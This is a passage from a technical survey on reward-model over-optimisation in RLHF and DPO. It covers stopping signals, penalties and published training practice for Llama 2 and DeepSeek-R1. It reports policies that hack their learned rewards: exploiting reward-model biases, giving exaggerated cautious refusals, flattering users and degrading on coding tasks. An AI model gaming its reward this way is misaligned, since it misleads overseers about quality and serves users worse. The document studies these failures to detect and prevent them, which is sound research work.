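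In principle, a team could calculate this limit at each checkpoint and keep the checkpoint where it is highest. Suppose that the initial policy's proxy scores are normally distributed and that training produces the optimal policies under a KL penalty. The policy is then g²/2 nats from its starting point, and χ² is exp(g²) − 1. With r = 0.4, the guaranteed gain peaks at less than 0.05 nats and disappears by about 0.17. Even with r = 0.9, it peaks at about 0.5 nats. In the 2020 summarisation study, human judges still preferred a policy's summaries to the reference summaries at 18 nats. Even a better estimate of r would not make this a useful stopping rule for ordinary RLHF, because the limit has to hold for every true reward with the given correlation, including those that penalise the answers the policy is moving towards.

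Both teams used their formulas as training penalties instead. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold standard. The initial policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, but the KL scores had a standard deviation of 0.27 across random seeds, so the difference may be due to chance. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the gold score to choose the penalty strengths. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer could not do this if the true reward were unknown.

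Liu and colleagues chose r by training with several values and keeping the policy with the best worst-case return. This gave r = 0.4 for their language model, but they write that there is "currently no principled method" for choosing r. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, partly because Liu and colleagues' method maximises worst-case return.

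Neither penalty is designed to find the peak in true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below the initial policy's. A policy whose true reward rises from 16.4 to 17.5 and then falls to 16.8 would not count as reward hacking, even though stopping at the peak would have produced a better model.

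## Anthropic's held-out reward model and later automatic stopping signals

A team that can't tell in advance how far its proxy departs from the true reward can look for signs of over-optimisation while the policy trains. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers adapted the usual check for overfitting, which is to keep some data back for testing. They split their preference comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one to train the policy and the other, the *held-out* reward model, only to grade the policy's answers.

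### One dataset, two reward models

The team used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained policies of every size against a 52-billion-parameter reward model in one set of runs, and against a reward model of the policy's own size in the other. They scored every policy with held-out reward models of all seven sizes. The zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary, so the researchers first subtracted each reward model's average score on a common set of several thousand samples.

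The two scores agreed closely early in training. They diverged after about 150,000 training samples, and from then on the reward model used for training scored the policy higher on average than the held-out one did. The 150,000 figure applies to this setup, in which answers had at most 32 tokens and PPO used each sample twice.

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. When policies trained against small reward models, the 52-billion-parameter held-out model eventually gave them low scores. Larger held-out models also separated good policies from bad ones more clearly, so a smaller one gives a weaker stopping signal. Splitting the comparison data between the two reward models seems to reduce their accuracy only slightly. In the formula Anthropic fitted to reward-model accuracy on its helpfulness data, halving the number of comparisons lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

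### Why a straight line gives no warning

For much of each run, the reward rose almost in proportion to √KL, the distance d used in earlier sections. The researchers' explanation is that training changes the policy only slightly. Suppose that it multiplies the probability of each answer y by 1 + εf(y), where ε is small and f averages zero over the initial policy's answers. Then

reward gain = ε · Cov(f, r)

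KL ≈ ε² · Var(f) / 2.

The gain grows with ε and the divergence with ε², so the gain grows with √KL. The lines for policies of different sizes were also roughly parallel, so the team suggested that one could train a small policy, measure its slope, and use that slope with a larger policy's score before training to predict the larger policy's reward.

The researchers took the straight line as a sign that the policy changed only slightly during most of the training, but the same line can appear after large changes. If the initial policy's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best policy under a KL penalty gains s√(2·KL), even when the penalty is weak and the policy has moved far.

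The line also describes the reward model's score, not quality, so the training reward can climb steadily along it well past the peak.

### Shared and separate errors

The experiment suggests stopping training when the held-out score stops rising. Stopping when the two scores first diverge would be too early. A gap between them means that some of the apparent gain is false, but the rest may still be real.

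The rule's weakness, as the Anthropic team acknowledged, is that the two reward models can make the same mistakes. Suppose that both models overrate the policy's answers by a *shared* error, and that the training model also has a *separate* error, which the policy learns to exploit. The held-out model has separate errors too, but assume that they average out because the policy has not trained against them. In this invented example, true quality at distance d is d − 0.1d², the shared error is 0.4d and the training model's separate error is 0.1d².

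| Distance d | KL | True quality | Shared error | Separate error | Training score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 nats | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 25 nats | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 49 nats | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 81 nats | 0.9 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 4.5 |

The training score rises linearly throughout. Quality peaks at d = 5, but the held-out score peaks at d = 7, so a team following the rule would stop late and keep 84% of the possible gain. If the shared error were twice as large, the held-out score would peak at d = 9 and the team would keep only 36%. If all the error were shared, the two scores would be identical and would keep rising. Two reward models can therefore agree closely either because both are right or because both are wrong in the same way.

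Training two reward models on separate halves of the data keeps them from sharing only some kinds of error. Lambert distinguishes *estimation error*, which comes from overfitting the training data, from *approximation error*, which arises when a reward model cannot fit people's preferences at all. Each model overfits different examples, so much of the estimation error is separate. Two models of the same design probably share much of their approximation error. They also share any fault in the labels, a problem that Gao and colleagues left out of their simulation.

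A team can reduce the overlap by using a different pretrained model and different labellers for the held-out reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues' work on ensembles supports changing the pretrained model, since reward models' scores for optimised answers differed more when the models came from different pretraining runs. Changing the labellers matters more where labellers are easily misled.

A forum commenter has proposed an experiment to measure how well the rule works. A gold reward model would label a limited number of comparisons, and two reward models would learn from different samples of them. One would train the policy, and the other would be used to determine when to stop training. The gold model's scores would then measure how much quality the rule had preserved. In a variant, the stopping model would learn from especially hard or adversarial cases, which might make its errors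 less like the training model's.

The proposal depends on not training the policy against the held-out reward model. If a team added that model's score to the reward, the policy would learn to exploit both reward models. Using the score only to choose among twenty checkpoints exploits its errors far less than thousands of weight updates would, although some noise in the score still affects the choice.

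In a later run, Anthropic also compared a reward model's predictions with the choices of crowdworkers, who talked to pairs of checkpoints and picked the better reply at each turn. The policy improved substantially, but by less than the reward model had predicted. Much of the difference arose because the reward model's test used conversations that other models had produced, with the policy writing only the last reply, whereas the crowdworkers talked to the checkpoints from the start. A held-out reward model tested on the same conversations could have overestimated the improvement for the same reason.

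### A threshold for each part of the reward

One stopping point may not suit every part of a reward. At an earlier stage of Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn and earns a high harmlessness score. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the preference data, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. Stopping sooner would have limited the over-optimisation for harmlessness but left helpfulness even less optimised. The team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

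*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) replaced the limit on training length with a limit on each component of the reward, called a *proxy point*. Increasing a component beyond its proxy point lowers the gold score.

Their policy was GPT-2, trained to write the next line of everyday conversations. The reward combined METEOR, which measures how closely the line's wording matches the real reply, with an intent score, which records whether the line has the same purpose as the real reply, such as asking a question.

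To find the thresholds, the team made ten training runs without a KL penalty, each optimising a single component, and measured both components and the gold score throughout. They then fitted a surface that predicts the gold score from the two components, and used the coordinates of its highest point as the thresholds. These differed from the thresholds found by looking at each component alone, because the components are correlated. The joint thresholds led to better policies.

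In the most successful version of the method, the policy stays as close as possible to the initial policy while bringing each component to its threshold. The software adjusts each component's weight during training:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (threshold − current value).

In the main runs, the intent threshold was 0.48. The weight on intent rises when the current value is below the threshold, such as 0.44, and falls when it is above, such as 0.50. The weight can become negative, in which case the reward penalises a high intent score. The software keeps every weight between −1 and 1. The policy can keep training after it reaches the thresholds because the reward no longer pushes it past them.

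This method scored better than ordinary PPO with fixed weights, which the team had also chosen from ten runs. The constrained policy was more stable when the researchers trained both for three times the planned 128,000 steps. Thresholds 10% too low gave a faster start but a lower final score, and thresholds 10% too high led to over-optimisation. A simpler variant, which maximised the reward and only capped each component, did worse, apparently because its weights swung back and forth.

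The gold standard in this study is weak evidence of what people would prefer. It averaged three measures of word overlap with the real reply and three measures of variety. Moskovitz and colleagues chose it so that it would peak and then decline as the two reward components rose, and they say they did not intend it to model human preferences. METEOR, one of those components, also measures word overlap, so the proxy and the gold standard have more in common than a reward model and a human judge might.

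The thresholds are expensive to find with human judges. Measuring ten runs at ten points each would cost about $24,000, at AlpacaFarm's price of $242 for the 805 judgements at each point. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a cheaper search within a single run. The search keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds, trains the policy to reach each pair, and measures the gold score there. It then replaces the worst pair with a new one, usually on the opposite side of the other two. Twenty such measurements would cost about $4,800 with human judges. The run took about 20 GPU-hours, while ten exploratory runs and a final one would take roughly 90 to 110. The search sometimes settled on a pair that was better only than those near it, and the researchers warn that the test task was easy, with two components and a small range of achievable thresholds.

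A threshold also applies to only one reward model and perhaps only one way of training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with a KL penalty reached a given proxy score at a shorter distance than one trained without it, so its gold score at that point was different. A threshold set from unpenalised runs could therefore stop a penalised policy before its gold score peaks. That does not seem to have happened here, since raising the thresholds made the policy worse.

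The threshold can also vary between repeated runs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a single learned reward model and used a gold model to locate the threshold. It repeated the procedure several times and kept the most cautious value.

### Flagging unusual answers

Other signals do not require a gold score for every checkpoint. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for answers that their reward model represents very differently from any the initial policy writes.

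Their reward model first converts an answer into a list of numbers, called a *latent vector*, and then calculates the score from that vector. Training encourages the vector to keep information that predicts people's preferences and to discard everything else. The team records the vectors of the initial policy's answers and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a new answer with vector z, the squared *Mahalanobis distance* is

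D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

This distance accounts for how much the initial policy's answers vary in each direction. Suppose the vector has two uncorrelated entries, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.25. An answer that differs from the mean by 1 in only the first entry is at distance 1, which is ordinary. A difference of 1 in only the second entry gives a distance of 4, which is very unusual.

If the initial policy's vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a known distribution, so the software can flag any answer that is farther out than 99% of the initial policy's answers would be. For vectors with two entries, the cut-off is a distance of about 3. About 1% of answers should be flagged at the start of training, and a rise to 10% would be easy to see in a few hundred answers, without any human judgements. Miao and colleagues propose using the flagged share to choose training settings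 and to stop a run early. The team training the model still has to decide how large a share is too large, and a few human comparisons would help to set that limit.

To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4 identify answers with common signs of reward hacking, such as excessive caution. These answers were consistently far from the initial policy's, while the trained policy's normal answers were not. The pattern held across 15 datasets and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B. It did not appear in an ordinary reward model, so a team would have to train the special kind of reward model to use this signal.

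The researchers also used the distance as a training penalty in place of the KL penalty. In the table below, GPT-4 compared Llama 2 7B policies trained against the same reward model. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the policy with the distance penalty.

| Test prompts | Against a KL penalty | Against no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 |
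| Anthropic, harmlessness | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |
| AlpacaFarm | 40.6 / 40.8 / 18.6 | 28.6 / 43.8 / 27.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 31.5 / 41.2 / 27.3 | 41.3 / 40.6 / 18.1 |

The KL penalty did worst on helpfulness and came much closer on the two sets of safety prompts. On helpfulness and AlpacaFarm prompts, the distance penalty gained little over no penalty at all. These results support the distance as a measure of reward hacking. However, they come from policies trained with a penalty, not from runs stopped early, so they don't show how well the flag locates a peak. GPT-4 also identified the hacked answers and judged the policies, so anything it consistently misses would affect both tests.

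A policy that learns to give an unusually good kind of answer may trigger the flag by mistake. More seriously, the flag can miss a bad answer if the latent vector does not capture what is wrong with it. If the reward model learned nothing about factual accuracy from the preference data, a fluent false answer could have much the same vector as a fluent true one. The policy could then become less accurate without raising the share of flagged answers.

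### Stopping when test scores fall

*EvalStop* monitors the policy's scores on tests outside the reward model, such as benchmarks or a held-out preference set. It is designed for cloud services that run many customers' training jobs on shared GPUs. If a job's test score falls at two evaluations in a row, the software ends the job, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the GPUs to another customer.

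The researchers tested the rule only in a simulator and trained no language models. Each simulation had 200 jobs, 80% of them RLHF runs. About 60% of those runs were programmed to over-optimise, with test scores that peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the other RLHF runs, the scores kept rising, with some noise, until the end.

| Stopping rule | Stopped jobs that were over-optimising (precision) | Over-optimising jobs that it stopped (recall) | False-positive rate |
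|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in the test score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Halfway through every RLHF run | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| When the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The second rule stops every healthy RLHF run, so its false-positive rate would be 100% if the calculation covered only those runs. Its 64.5% rate makes sense if the calculation also includes the other kinds of job, which this rule never stops. If so, the first rule wrongly stopped one or two of roughly 70 healthy RLHF runs in each simulation, or a little over 2%.

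Even when detection was accurate, the rule saved only about 10% of the planned computing time, because it stops a job only after the score has fallen twice. The simulation evaluated each job after every 15% of the run. A score that peaks 60% of the way through the run can fall at 75% and again at 90%, so the job stops with only 10% of the run left. Evaluating every 5% raised the saving to 24%, while evaluating every 30% reduced it to less than 1%.

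The low rate of false alarms depends partly on how the simulator defines a healthy run. If a run has levelled off, so that six successive scores differ only by independent noise, the chance that the score falls twice in a row at some point is about 52%. Stopping such a run does little harm if it would have stayed level, but some runs improve again after a pause. In the simulator, precision stayed above 91% for noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.05.

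Real test scores can also move differently from people's preferences. Anthropic found that RLHF lowered the average score of its smaller models on seven standard benchmarks, even though crowdworkers' preferences showed that small models had improved as assistants. If the customer had chosen those benchmarks, the rule might have stopped useful training. The rule can also let harmful training continue if the tests do not cover what is going wrong. For example, a policy may flatter its users more and more while its arithmetic score stays the same.

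### Choosing a signal

The methods differ in what a team has to provide and in the kinds of mistake they make:

| Signal | What the team needs | Likely to stop too late if | Likely to stop too early if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out reward model | A second set of comparisons and a second large reward model | Both models overrate the same answers | The held-out model underrates good answers of an unfamiliar kind |
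| Thresholds on the reward | Gold evaluations at many points, repeated for each new reward model | The gold standard has flaws that the policy exploits | The policy reaches the threshold at a shorter distance than in the exploratory runs |
| Unusual latent vectors | A special reward model and a sample of the initial policy's answers | Bad answers have ordinary vectors | Good answers have unusual vectors |
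| Falling test scores | Frequent tests that reflect the intended use | The tests do not cover the fault | Noise or an unimportant skill lowers the score |

A held-out reward model and a latent-vector flag take little compute to run at every checkpoint, but both are usually trained on judgements from the same labellers as the training reward model. If those labellers prefer confident answers to correct ones, both signals may fail to detect the problem, so using them together would add little protection. A test with known correct answers could detect it. Combining such a test with one of these signals therefore makes more sense than using two reward models with similar training data.

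A team can also pause training when an automatic signal appears and ask people to compare the latest checkpoint with an earlier one. This takes much less human effort than judging every checkpoint, and a false alarm briefly delays the run instead of ending it.

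## Direct preference optimisation: decline within one pass over the data

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, trains a policy directly on preference comparisons. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, so it is simpler than PPO and takes less compute, but it also leaves a team without a proxy score to monitor. The policy's quality can still rise and then fall, sometimes before training has used every comparison once.

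### How the loss works

DPO starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which changes each answer's initial probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). Solving for the reward r gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward function, and the first term is the policy's *implicit reward*. The usual loss for training a reward model uses only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the second term cancels. Putting the implicit reward into that loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison, −log σ(z), where

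z = β · [ log( π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x) ) ].

As before, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Training widens the gap z by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy does not generate any answers during training.

The coefficient β limits how far the policy moves. To match a 73% preference (z = 1), the ratio between the two answers' probabilities must change by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10^43 at β = 0.01. Spread over a 48-token summary, that is a factor of about 1.2 per token at β = 0.1 and about 8 at β = 0.01. A small β therefore allows a large KL divergence. Training length in DPO has to be stated as a share of a pass over the comparisons, along with β, because both affect how far the policy moves.

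### A peak in the first quarter of the data

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured the decline and compared DPO with SLiC and IPO, two related methods that apply different losses to the same gap z.

| Method | Loss | When it stops widening the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | Never | Clear decline |
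| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | At z = 1 | Similar to DPO |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | At z = 1, and it narrows wider gaps | Lower KL and less decline |

The policies were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The team trained each for one pass over 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven values of β for each method. The gold standard was the share of 256 held-out posts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

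The win rates for all three methods rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The decline also appeared within single runs. With a large KL budget (a small β), most runs did best in the first 25% of the pass, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. A quarter of the pass is about 23,000 comparisons, or 180 weight updates. The paper doesn't give an equivalent figure for small KL budgets. One caption says that the smaller models declined "particularly under a low KL budget", but this contradicts the main text and should probably refer to a weak KL constraint instead.

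A win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a single run would be weak evidence of a peak. The pattern is more convincing because it recurred across methods and model sizes, and in a check with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data. The position of the peak is less certain. Rafailov and colleagues tested only four intermediate checkpoints per run, so quality may have peaked well before or after the 25% mark. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 150 updates. If the rate then stayed constant, the first quarter of the pass accounted for only about a sixth of the learning rate summed over the run, so a team with a shorter warm-up could reach the peak sooner.

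The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to over-optimise almost immediately, whereas the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In the OpenAI experiments with PPO, however, policies of two sizes peaked at nearly the same divergence. The results probably differ because a DPO policy also serves as its own reward model, so a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model, and smaller reward models gave earlier peaks in the OpenAI study.

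### Which curve fits

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the formula that OpenAI's researchers had found for reinforcement learning in 2022, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score:

R = d(α − b log d)

The coefficient b, which the paper calls β, is not the β in the DPO loss. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape OpenAI's researchers used for best-of-n, fit about as well as the formula.

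The choice of curve matters for a team that wants to predict the peak from early checkpoints. In the earlier example with invented scores at 4 and 16 nats, the formula with the logarithm put the peak at 46 nats, while a quadratic in d through the same two points puts it at about 18. Until someone shows which curve describes DPO better, a team should measure the peak rather than extrapolate to it.

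### Controlling length does not remove the peak

DPO policies also learn to write increasingly long answers, so Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the loss of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The corrected policy had higher length-adjusted win rates, but it did worse than the ordinary policy over part of the KL range, and its win rate still rose and then fell. The researchers thought the correction might have made over-optimisation worse.

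They also found that an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward best for the smallest model and for policies with small KL budgets. They hypothesise that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad. Length is one such feature, and correcting for it leaves others for the policy to exploit.

### The loss does not restrain unseen answers

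The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each comparison. Suppose that the initial policy gives answer A 10% of the time, answer B 10% and other answers 80%, and that people prefer A. Compare two trained policies:

| Policy | A | B | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| First trained policy | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| Second trained policy | 0.9% | 0.1% | 99% |

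Both trained policies make A nine times as likely as B, so they have the same loss. But the second has almost stopped giving the good answer, and nobody has judged most of the answers it gives instead. Rafailov and colleagues prove a general version of this for datasets with conflicting preferences, where infinitely many policies can minimise the loss while giving probability to answers outside the data. PPO at least applies a score and a KL penalty to the policy's new answers, whereas DPO applies neither.

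The researchers then trained a small network on an artificial task with a single comparison, where they could track the probability of every possible sequence. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the training data. Results varied a good deal between repeated DPO runs, as expected if many solutions have the same loss.

Language models show part of the same pattern. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO sharply lowered the likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers, including on test data. Since probabilities add up to one, other answers must have become more likely. These need not be strange answers, since *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the probability can move to whichever answer was already most likely. Another cause, described in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025),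 is that an update on one comparison also changes the probability of similar answers in other comparisons. Training on a single pair raised the preferred answer's likelihood, but the combined effect of many pairs could lower it.

Stopping as soon as the preferred answers become less likely would be too early. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, win rates at first improved while this likelihood fell, and declined only after it had fallen further. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that some of the fall is a normal part of learning. If the preferences reward many different qualities, the policy has to spread its probability more widely, which leaves less for the answers that used to be likely.

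### Is it the same problem as in reinforcement learning?

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* treats DPO's decline as a separate problem, arguing that DPO overfits a fixed dataset, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning finds new answers that its reward model overrates. This describes the two procedures fairly, but repeated training on the same comparisons cannot explain a decline in the first quarter of the first pass, before any comparison has been used twice.

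Ordinary checks for overfitting are also bad at finding the peak. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between win rate and either the loss or the share of comparisons that the implicit reward ranked correctly. For IPO, win rate was weakly related to ranking accuracy, but only because larger models did better on both.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on newer models in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from several language models. The checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses went with better win rates.

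In their experiments, DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes over the data before it dropped, so the peak does not always come within one pass, as it did in the 2024 result. They trained only small sets of added weights, about 0.5–1.5% of each model's total, which may have made the policy change more slowly. Their models and data also differed from those used in 2024, so the cause of the later peak is uncertain.

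### Repairs

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why DPO's restraint weakens as the policy moves. Let ρ be the expression in square brackets in the definition of z. While ρ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − (β/2) · ρ + (β²/8) · ρ².

The second term pushes the preferred and rejected answers apart, and the third term counteracts this. If the answers came from the current policy, minimising the third term would have the same effect as a KL penalty. But the dataset's answers come from the initial policy or another model, so as training changes the policy, the third term does less to restrain it on the answers it now writes.

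The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B for two passes over Reddit summaries. A gold reward model supplied the preferences and judged the results. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the variants designed to prevent over-optimisation peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. This result, from a newer model and a different judge, agrees fairly well with the 2024 study.

Their repair multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight:

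weight = π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)

For the first trained policy in the table above, the weight is 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. For the second, it is 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009, so the comparison has almost no further influence. Training therefore fades out as the policy stops giving the answers in the data, which Nguyen and colleagues compare to early stopping without an evaluation set. At β = 0.01, their policy levelled off at about 30 nats and did not decline. The gains on ordinary benchmarks were smaller. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted policy's answers to the dataset's 74% of the time, compared with 71% for DPO.

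Barla and colleagues instead split the comparisons into two or three parts and trained a separate DPO policy on each. When generating text, their software favours only what is likely under all the policies. Win rates then rose and stayed level. At its best checkpoint, the Llama-based ensemble won 76% of comparisons with the initial model, while two other remedies won 70–71%. The drawbacks are that generation is slower and there is no single policy that a team could train further. The proof that the method avoids over-optimisation covers only problems small enough to list every prompt and answer.

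A simpler option is to adjust the KL penalty during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that this achieves a higher best score than DPO, but the result does not help a team decide when to stop training.

### How often to save and test checkpoints

Saving a checkpoint only at the end of each pass would have missed the best policies in the 2024 study. Evenly spaced checkpoints within a pass can miss them too. For example, if quality peaks at 10% of the pass and the first checkpoint is at 25%, the gain at that checkpoint would be only about a fifth of the peak gain. This assumes that distance grows in proportion to the number of updates and that OpenAI's formula for reinforcement learning holds.

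It is safer to place each checkpoint about twice as far into the pass as the one before, for example at 3%, 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100%. If the peak falls anywhere in that range, at least one checkpoint keeps about 94% of the gain under the same assumptions, or 89% if the quadratic in d is the right curve. Each test has to compare answers that the policy writes, because the held-out loss is a poor guide. A model judge can narrow the choice to two or three checkpoints for people to compare.

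The same schedule helps in choosing β. A team that compares values of β only at the end of a pass will tend to prefer large ones, because the policies trained with small values have already declined by then. One of those policies may have been better 12% of the way through the pass than any policy was at the end.

Some developers vary the amount of data instead. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models, describes training with DPO for one pass at several learning rates and dataset sizes, then choosing among the results with benchmarks and hand-written questions. The developers treated dataset size as an important setting because they had found that "early stopping is important" in preference training. However, a full run on a smaller dataset may differ from an early checkpoint of a longer run, because only the full run will have completed any planned reduction in the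 learning rate.

The choice of preference pairs matters as well as their number. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), DPO on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality did about as well as DPO on all 16,500, and even 1,000 such pairs improved the model. A team that filters its data this way should test early checkpoints again, because a quarter of a pass over the filtered pairs may move the policy more or less than a quarter of a pass over the original set.

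## Three production models: Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o

In most of the studies so far, researchers trained past the peak on purpose to measure the decline. A company training a model for release wants to stop before the decline, but rarely has the resources to map the whole curve first. Meta and DeepSeek have published how long they trained Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 against learned rewards. OpenAI has explained why its checks missed a serious fault in an update to GPT-4o.

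### Llama 2: a few hundred iterations and fresh comparisons

Llama 2 is a family of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Meta produced the chat versions in five rounds. According to *Llama 2* (2023), PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations, and the team stopped them early based on evaluations on held-out prompts.

In each iteration, the policy generated 512 answers and training updated its weights eight times. A run therefore used about 100,000 to 200,000 answers and 1,600 to 3,200 updates, somewhat fewer of both than InstructGPT's run. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, so its run would have lasted between 18 and 37 hours. The KL coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

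In describing its stopping rule, the team did not specify how it scored the answers to held-out prompts. To choose between versions of the model, it first used scores from its latest reward models, which was quick and cheap, and asked people to judge only the major versions. If it also used those scores to decide when to stop PPO runs, the held-out prompts would have given little protection against over-optimisation.

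As a further check, Meta scored answers with a second, more general reward model and saw no divergence between its scores and those of the main reward models. This evidence is weakened by an overlap in training data. The second model learned from open preference datasets that also supplied part of the helpfulness model's data, so the two may have shared some errors. Meta also asked GPT-4 to compare Llama 2 with ChatGPT. Llama 2's lead was smaller than when Meta's own reward models judged, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the comparisons.

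The best check took almost no extra work, because annotators were already comparing answers for the next round's training data. Some of these answers came from the new model and some from the previous one, so the annotators' choices also showed whether the new model was better. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. If only 1% of them had compared one version with the next, Meta could have used those 14,000 judgements to detect a difference of about one percentage point. However, this check compares whole versions after a round has ended, so it can't be used to choose the best checkpoint within a run.

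Annotators supplied new comparisons every week. Before each round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of its latest models' answers to keep the reward model accurate on those answers. Meta's researchers suggest that these repeated updates may be why they saw no divergence.

Up to the fourth version of Llama 2, the team used only *rejection sampling*, which fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n answers. They added PPO only at the end, so Llama 2 does not show that refreshing the reward model keeps a long series of PPO runs safe. By the usual formula, choosing the best of 100 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only 3.6 nats from the model being sampled, but some abilities still got worse. The third version, trained only on the second version's answers, was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier ones. Adding the best answers from all previous rounds fixed this.

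*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) suggests that retraining a reward model is not always enough. The researchers trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. They retrained the reward model on bad habits found in the policy's answers, but this did not prevent reward hacking. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. Adding penalties for specific habits, and updating them during training, allowed longer training and produced better answers, but a penalty can only be added after the habit has appeared. The failure of retraining may not carry over to Meta's method, because this study targeted particular habits, whereas Meta collected broad human judgements of its latest models.

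### DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards for the last 400 steps

DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used *rule-based rewards* for mathematics, coding and logic. With these, a program compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The company did not use reward models for these tasks because its researchers had found that policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models, as Meta did, would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

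Rule-based rewards allowed much longer runs. The team trained an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with these rewards alone for 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

No simple rule can grade advice or an essay, so the team trained two reward models for general prompts. The *helpfulness* reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. The team also kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary that the user reads, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. The *safety* reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled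 safe or unsafe, scores both the reasoning and the summary.

The team trained R1 in four stages:

1. supervised training on thousands of example conversations with reasoning
2. reinforcement learning focused on reasoning
3. supervised training on both reasoning and general tasks
4. reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps.

In the last stage, the team used general prompts and preference rewards only in the final 400 steps, because it had found that training longer with preference rewards could lead to reward hacking.

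An appendix plots an example in which the reward tended to rise as training with the helpfulness reward model continued, while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, fell. The researchers explain that the policy had learned to exploit biases in the reward model, which can worsen performance on tasks that need complex reasoning.

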